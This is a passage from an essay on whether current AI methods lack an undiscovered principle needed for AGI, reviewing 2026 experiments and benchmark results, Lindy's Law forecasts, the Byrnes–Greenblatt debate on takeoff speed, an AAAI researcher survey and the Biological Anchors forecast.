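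*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. The paper compares several such models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest training text | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% |
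| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% |

The models trained on old text are roughly as capable as GPT-2, and some are weaker. None of them has derived general relativity, but failure by models this weak is little evidence that new principles are needed. They are weak partly because of the quality of the text. When Levine and colleagues trained a model on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books, it learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT, which would still be much weaker than the systems that now do expert mathematics. Because old text is scarce, a failure may show only that present methods need a lot of data.

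A success could mislead too, if later knowledge had got into the training data. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, both from the 1940s, because some modern material got past the filters. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to train it to hold a conversation, which could introduce modern ideas in subtler ways.

### Hiding an idea from a modern model

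The alternative is to remove one idea from a strong modern model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model forget a result, along with everything that would reveal it, and then testing whether the model can derive the result again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this with 20 basic algorithms and three small models in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. Without hints, nine of the algorithms were never reinvented by any model.

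One of the nine was Strassen's method, which multiplies two tables of numbers in fewer steps than the obvious way. The largest of the three models never found it alone, but with a step-by-step explanation it wrote a working program in 88% of attempts, so it lacked only the idea. Failing to find the method doesn't put the model below human level, since the method surprised mathematicians in 1969 and few programmers would think of it. Unlearning can also leave traces of the idea, which makes the test too easy, or damage related knowledge, which makes the test too hard.

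Changing the names doesn't always hide a famous discovery. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a language model had to pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the facts. It was right 87% of the time when it could recognise the episode from history or from an invented control, and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers had replaced all the names. The exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time because the theory's central formula is recognisable whatever the letters stand for.

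An invented world avoids this problem, since no book describes its laws. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 14 simulated rooms of balls and boxes, each with one altered law of physics. The researchers didn't tell the models that anything was unusual. GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, while the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told Astra that the laws might differ and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

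In one room, a hidden force pushes a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any movable object pauses the force for a while. Astra noticed the ball start moving by itself, postponed its planned collision test, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded the same movement but continued with its plan. Giving Astra 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40.

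The experiment's task comes close to what Zahavy thinks language models can't do, and one language model sometimes did it. Its success rate of 16.7% is low, but interpreting that rate requires knowing how people would do in the same rooms. Another OpenAI model judged the reports, so having people check them would also help.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that physics may have no simple, testable revolutions left to find, which is another possible reason AI could fail in real science. If AI could discover theories in invented worlds and rediscover old ones, yet found nothing comparable in the real world, the cause might be the state of physics rather than AI.

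### Brain maps and emulation

None of these tests can show which principles the brain uses. Marblestone told Patel that the unknowns are hard to separate. Nobody knows whether the cortex learns by something like backpropagation, or exactly how its areas connect, so it is hard to test one idea without assuming others. A connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, would remove some of the guesswork.

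In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A year later the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 500 million synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched films. A whole mouse brain has around 500 times the volume of that sample and a human brain more than a million times, and by late 2026 nobody had mapped either.

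Using the mouse map, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues reported in 2025 that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect, even across different areas of the visual cortex. They then trained artificial recurrent networks on a simple task and found that the same pattern developed. This bears on the search for missing principles because deep learning produced a wiring rule also found in the cortex.

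A map of the brain's connections records them at one moment, but a learning rule describes how they change, so researchers would need to combine maps with recordings made during learning. They could then look for specific features, such as the separate error cells that Max and colleagues predict.

A working emulation, a simulation that reproduces a brain's activity from its map, would allow much stronger tests. Researchers could switch off one feature everywhere, such as the nonlinear response of dendrites, and see which abilities suffered, which nobody can do as cleanly in a living person. But an emulation could also work without anyone understanding it. Neuroscience's standard tools failed to explain how a microprocessor works when Jonas and Kording tried them, even though the two had its complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor. Maps and emulations will probably be most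 useful for choosing between theories that are already precise.

### The record of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, put the best AI score at 0.5% when it launched the games in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the context window. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models.

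Someone who thinks present methods are enough can point to this impressive record. In six months the games went from nearly impossible to mostly solved, and better handling of the context window accounted for much of what remained. Someone who thinks a principle is missing can answer that engineers designed the context management, whereas a person decides what to remember without help. Running older models with the same harness would help separate the two explanations. If their scores also jumped, the harness would account for much of the improvement. Because companies keep many details of their models secret, outsiders can't be sure that Astra uses only published principles.

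Progress on FrontierMath was just as fast. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, and by September 2026 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected or removed many faulty problems between those dates, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Anyone who predicted that these problems would require an undiscovered principle should now be much less confident.

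Agents did less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the answers couldn't have been in their training text. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a limit, and stronger models have appeared since.

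In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity he had developed with Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), one physicist pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the proposal a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory holds up, it won't show how much Astra could have done alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that researchers choose an unsolved problem and record the question, the available information and the human contributions before anyone knows the result. A success under those conditions would be much better evidence than a rediscovery or a joint paper.

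Together, the results of 2026 count against the idea that present methods can't handle hard reasoning or unfamiliar games. They are weaker evidence that these methods can choose what to investigate and judge whether a result is worth having, because Astra rarely succeeded in the altered rooms and the research agents fell short.

### When moving the goalposts is fair

Byrnes predicts that no language model will ever build a billion-dollar company unaided. A success would prove him wrong, but the task is too far beyond benchmarks for any benchmark score to do so. The lack of a success so far is weak evidence for him, because most people would fail too, building such a company takes years, and an AI would also face legal and practical obstacles unrelated to intelligence. Comparing AI with human founders who had the same money and the same few months would give results sooner.

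Critics complain that people like Byrnes name a new requirement whenever AI meets the last one. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel admits to doing this and argues that some of it is justified. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his idea of what the work required had been too narrow.

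That lesson is reasonable, but it should also make him less sure of his next list of requirements. To his credit, he wrote down what he expected for 2030. He predicted significant progress on continual learning and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but not the automation of all knowledge work, so he will have been wrong if AI has automated all of it by then.

Patel also describes a disagreement that an experiment could test. A biologist told an AI researcher that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a network to do that. Patel objects that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so it is impractical to build special training for each, whereas a new employee picks them up. An experimenter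 could give an AI and a new employee the same week of feedback in a laboratory whose slides neither had seen, then compare how well they did on a dozen such tasks. Beforehand, Patel and the AI researcher could each state what score would change their mind.

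## What a missing principle would mean for forecasts

Even if AI lacks a principle, AGI isn't necessarily far off, because the principle might be found and put to use quickly. People who think a principle is missing often conclude that AGI must be far off. In his 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models can never be AGI and that someone will have to invent a new paradigm, meaning a change as large as the transformer or deep learning. He then asks how long people should expect to wait for it.

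### A rule for forecasting in ignorance

Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* he explains it with geysers. A passer-by who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, because arriving just before one would be an extraordinary coincidence. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

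The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a paradigm is a years old and will last T years in total. If today is a random moment in its life, the fraction that has passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within t years if T is less than a + t, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + t). The chance of this is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, so it was nine years old when Alexander wrote. The chance of a successor is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, within three years and 9/(9 + 9), or 50%, within nine years. He dates modern deep learning from 2010, which makes it sixteen years old and puts the chance of a successor within five years at 5/21, or 24%. He therefore thinks a sceptic who expects AGI to need a change as big as either of these should allow a 25% chance that AGI comes within three to five years. People who think language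 models will lead to AGI expect it on about the same schedule.

He thinks the actual wait is probably shorter. Later discoveries may be harder to make, but growing fields attract more researchers, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He also expects little delay between invention and use, since companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building up the computing power they now have.

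However, the formula also gives a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years. So it is a good argument against being sure that AGI is far off, but it doesn't show that AGI is near.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting date. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises this problem of how to define the thing whose age counts. The dates below come from Alexander's list of landmarks, except for 1978, when Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex carries out one basic operation.

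| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Mountcastle's proposal, 1978 | 48 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

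Someone who thinks AI lacks the cortex's learning algorithm could reasonably count the years of searching from 1978, because neuroscientists have been looking for that algorithm since at least then. The chance of finding it within five years is then 5/53, or 9%. Alexander's dates fit the view of LeCun, who expects AGI to use deep learning without language models, better than they fit Byrnes's view.

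The rule is also meant for people who know only how old something is, and we know more than that. Alexander's list has a gap of 43 years between the multilayer perceptron and deep learning, then one of seven years before the transformer. This could mean that the gaps are shrinking, or that they vary too much for any one of them to be a guide. We also aren't asking at a random moment. People began to argue about what comes after the transformer because it had succeeded. In 2018, the rule would have given even odds of a successor by 2019, and none came.

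The next paradigm also might not contain the missing principle. If there is a 50% chance that it does, the 24% chance of a successor to deep learning within five years implies a 12% chance of a successor that leads to AGI.

Alexander's last argument is that companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while the present one keeps improving. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume where it left off. This is plausible if the missing principle has been proposed but not scaled up, and much less plausible if nobody has thought of it yet. Smaller laboratories that can't afford to compete on scale already have good reason to try the existing proposals. None of those proposals has overtaken the transformer, which is some evidence against an easy replacement. A stall might also frighten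 investors and leave less money for the search.

### Five to twenty-five years, then very little warning

Byrnes, who is much surer than Alexander that a principle is missing, doesn't think this means AGI is safely far away either. In 2025 he guessed that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, though he stressed that nobody knows. Under Alexander's rule, the chance that a successor to the transformer arrives in that window is less than 40%, because the rule puts more weight on both very early and very late dates.

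Byrnes defends his range of 2030 to 2050 against objections from both sides. To people who think 2030 is too early, he points out that the field went from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in only five years, even though it had to build data centres and train thousands of experts along the way. A new paradigm could use the data centres and experts that already exist. Others think 2050 is too late, and he replies that hard problems can stay unsolved for decades, even when a solution would be worth a great deal. Judging by the current state of the research, he doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years, but he doesn't rule it out.

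Byrnes's most unusual claim is that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work to turn it into superintelligence, meaning AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By contrast, AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, puts the work at millions of person-years. Byrnes also expects training to take only a couple of weeks and so little computation that tens of thousands of groups could afford it.

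He gets such low figures by contrasting two ways of learning. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks they are then limited by what people have written. A brain-like learner would have to build its understanding from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get it well beyond any human. Similarly, a brain-like learner would do nothing remarkable until its learning method was almost complete.

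If intelligence depends on a principle not yet discovered, forecasters can't use trends in language models to predict AGI. A new method based on that principle would also give them almost no warning. Even a year before superintelligence, the method might look like a minor research topic with a few uses in robotics.

### The case for a gradual arrival

Greenblatt's main objection is that a weak version of the new method would come first. Researchers would find part of the brain's algorithm before the rest and combine it with language models, so its benefits would appear gradually. The early version would also be inefficient. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would use a far larger cluster of chips to train a system that could automate much of AI research.

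Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and he estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from skilled to strongly superhuman. That increase isn't huge by AI standards, but a company whose training run was already expensive couldn't make it overnight. He expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, or perhaps as long as a decade.

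Byrnes replied that slow progress would require an obstacle that lets the AI do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research. He couldn't think of one. Greenblatt suggested efficiency, since the first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time. Byrnes answered that once researchers understood the brain's method in outline, they could find the details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He also doubted that parts of the brain's method would improve language models, because he thought only the cortex's own algorithm was still unknown.

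The record so far favours Greenblatt. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's review of an older forecast, finds only two sharp bends in the main AI trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of task AI can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when models learned to reason at length before answering. The newer network designs have only matched the transformer, which is also consistent with gradual progress. This is only moderate evidence against Byrnes, since he is predicting a different kind of learner. But he has no measurement to support his figure of 0 to 30 person-years, which depends on the brain's method being both simple and useless until nearly complete. If an incomplete version helps at all, forecasters should first see it in a small network that improves unusually fast as it grows.

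### If AI helps to find the principle

Alexander expects the search to speed up once AI systems contribute to research. How much they could shorten the search depends on which parts of the work they can speed up. Suppose people would need 20 years to find the principle, spending half of that time writing code and running experiments and the other half thinking of ideas and judging results. If AI made only the coding and experiments ten times faster, the search would take 1 + 10 = 11 years. If it made all of the work ten times faster, the search would take two years.

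The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much closer to the 11-year case, since they did all the engineering but produced research that the original authors rejected. Anyone who believes that language models can't invent new explanations should expect the same result in any search for a new principle. But a search for a better combination of known parts might require less originality and many experiments, and agents could shorten that search considerably.

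Byrnes disagrees with people who expect AI to find the next paradigm, because he thinks language models will remain useful tools, in the same category as search engines and programming libraries. He also says he isn't sure it would matter to him if they were right, since he is mainly worried about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

However, whether language models could find the missing principle matters a great deal for the date of AGI. If they could, present methods would lead to AGI even though no language model would itself become one. Forecasters could then keep extrapolating the progress of language models, and would have to predict when the models will be good enough at research to find the principle.

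### What researchers say about current methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by 24 experienced researchers, who also drew on the views of the wider field (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Their survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

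The survey had 475 participants. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% were mainly from academia and 53% from North America. Only 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, although companies train nearly all of the largest models. Academics may be more detached, or they may know less about what the newest systems can do.

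Participants also chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31%, or about 147 people, answered the questions on embodied AI, and AAAI (2025) warns that this group was self-selected. If a similar share answered the question about AGI, the 76% would represent about 110 people. Participants answered before the rapid progress on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, so some may have since changed their minds.

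The question's wording would be a problem even with a perfect sample. A researcher could answer "unlikely" because she thinks a principle is undiscovered, because she expects good training text to run out, or because she thinks AGI needs a known method of continual learning that nobody has yet made work at scale. It is also unclear whether "current AI approaches" includes long reasoning and tool use. And the question gave no time frame for AGI, so someone who expects a new paradigm in three years would give the same answer as someone who expects one in fifty.

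The report's criticisms of current AI don't distinguish between these possibilities. According to The Decoder, the report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for events and reasoning about causes. Researchers have published ideas for dealing with all of these. The chapter on embodied AI says the field may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for agents with human-level performance in the physical world, and its writers see no intrinsic obstacle to building them.

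Surveys like this one are even weaker evidence about whether the cortex uses an unknown algorithm, because most AI researchers don't study the cortex. In the embodied AI part, 80% agreed that it helps to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy, but an idea can be helpful without being necessary. Respondents' doubts about scaling may also rest on the disputed comparison with the brain, in which case the survey adds no new evidence for that comparison.

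### Forecasts that start from the brain's computation

Some forecasters try to avoid the question of principles by asking when computers will be powerful enough. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020. She made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Some were based on the human brain, and the largest was 10⁴⁵ operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra then estimated how fast the available computation would grow and calculated when it would reach a weighted average of her guesses. The result centred on the 2050s.

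Even powerful computers need the right program to produce intelligence. Cotra distinguished steady improvements in algorithms from "breakthrough" progress that would make an impossible task feasible. Steady improvements are easy to include in a forecast based on computing power, because halving the computation an algorithm needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. But if a principle is missing, the forecaster has to assume that someone will find it by the time the chips are ready.

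Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's method had held up well but that one bad estimate had made its forecast wrong. She had expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the real figure was about 200%. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result halves in under eight months, rather than the 32 months her estimate implied.

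Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress measured how quickly researchers reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet. AlexNet was an easy target by then, and later work found much faster progress on harder tasks. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

With the other errors included, she had expected effective computation, which counts both chips and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later model by Tom Davidson, the estimated date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

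Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had objected that a new paradigm would make these calculations irrelevant. He argued that nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920, and that no steady trend in efficiency describes that change. Alexander found that no such shift had occurred by February 2026, and that progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra had assumed. But he gave Yudkowsky credit for saying that AGI could come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded early or because someone found something better.

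The review is good evidence that forecasters can predict how fast effective computation grows if they have the right figures. It can't confirm that enough computation produces AGI, because there was no agreement that AGI existed when Alexander wrote. He notes that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect, but they are looking at the same trends. The corrected model's date for AGI therefore assumes that AGI doesn't require an undiscovered principle.

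A forecaster who isn't sure about that condition can combine the two cases. Suppose she gives AGI a 70% chance within five years if present methods are enough, and a 12% chance if a principle is missing, using Alexander's rule for deep learning and even odds that the next paradigm is the right one. If she thinks it equally likely that a principle is missing or not, her overall forecast is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 12% = 41%

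If she became 80% sure that a principle is missing, her forecast would fall to about 24%. So even under Alexander's rule, the dispute about the brain greatly affects forecasts for the next few years, though it matters less over longer periods. The same assumptions give a 28% chance of AGI within 20 years if a principle is missing, which is too high to treat AGI as a problem for another century.
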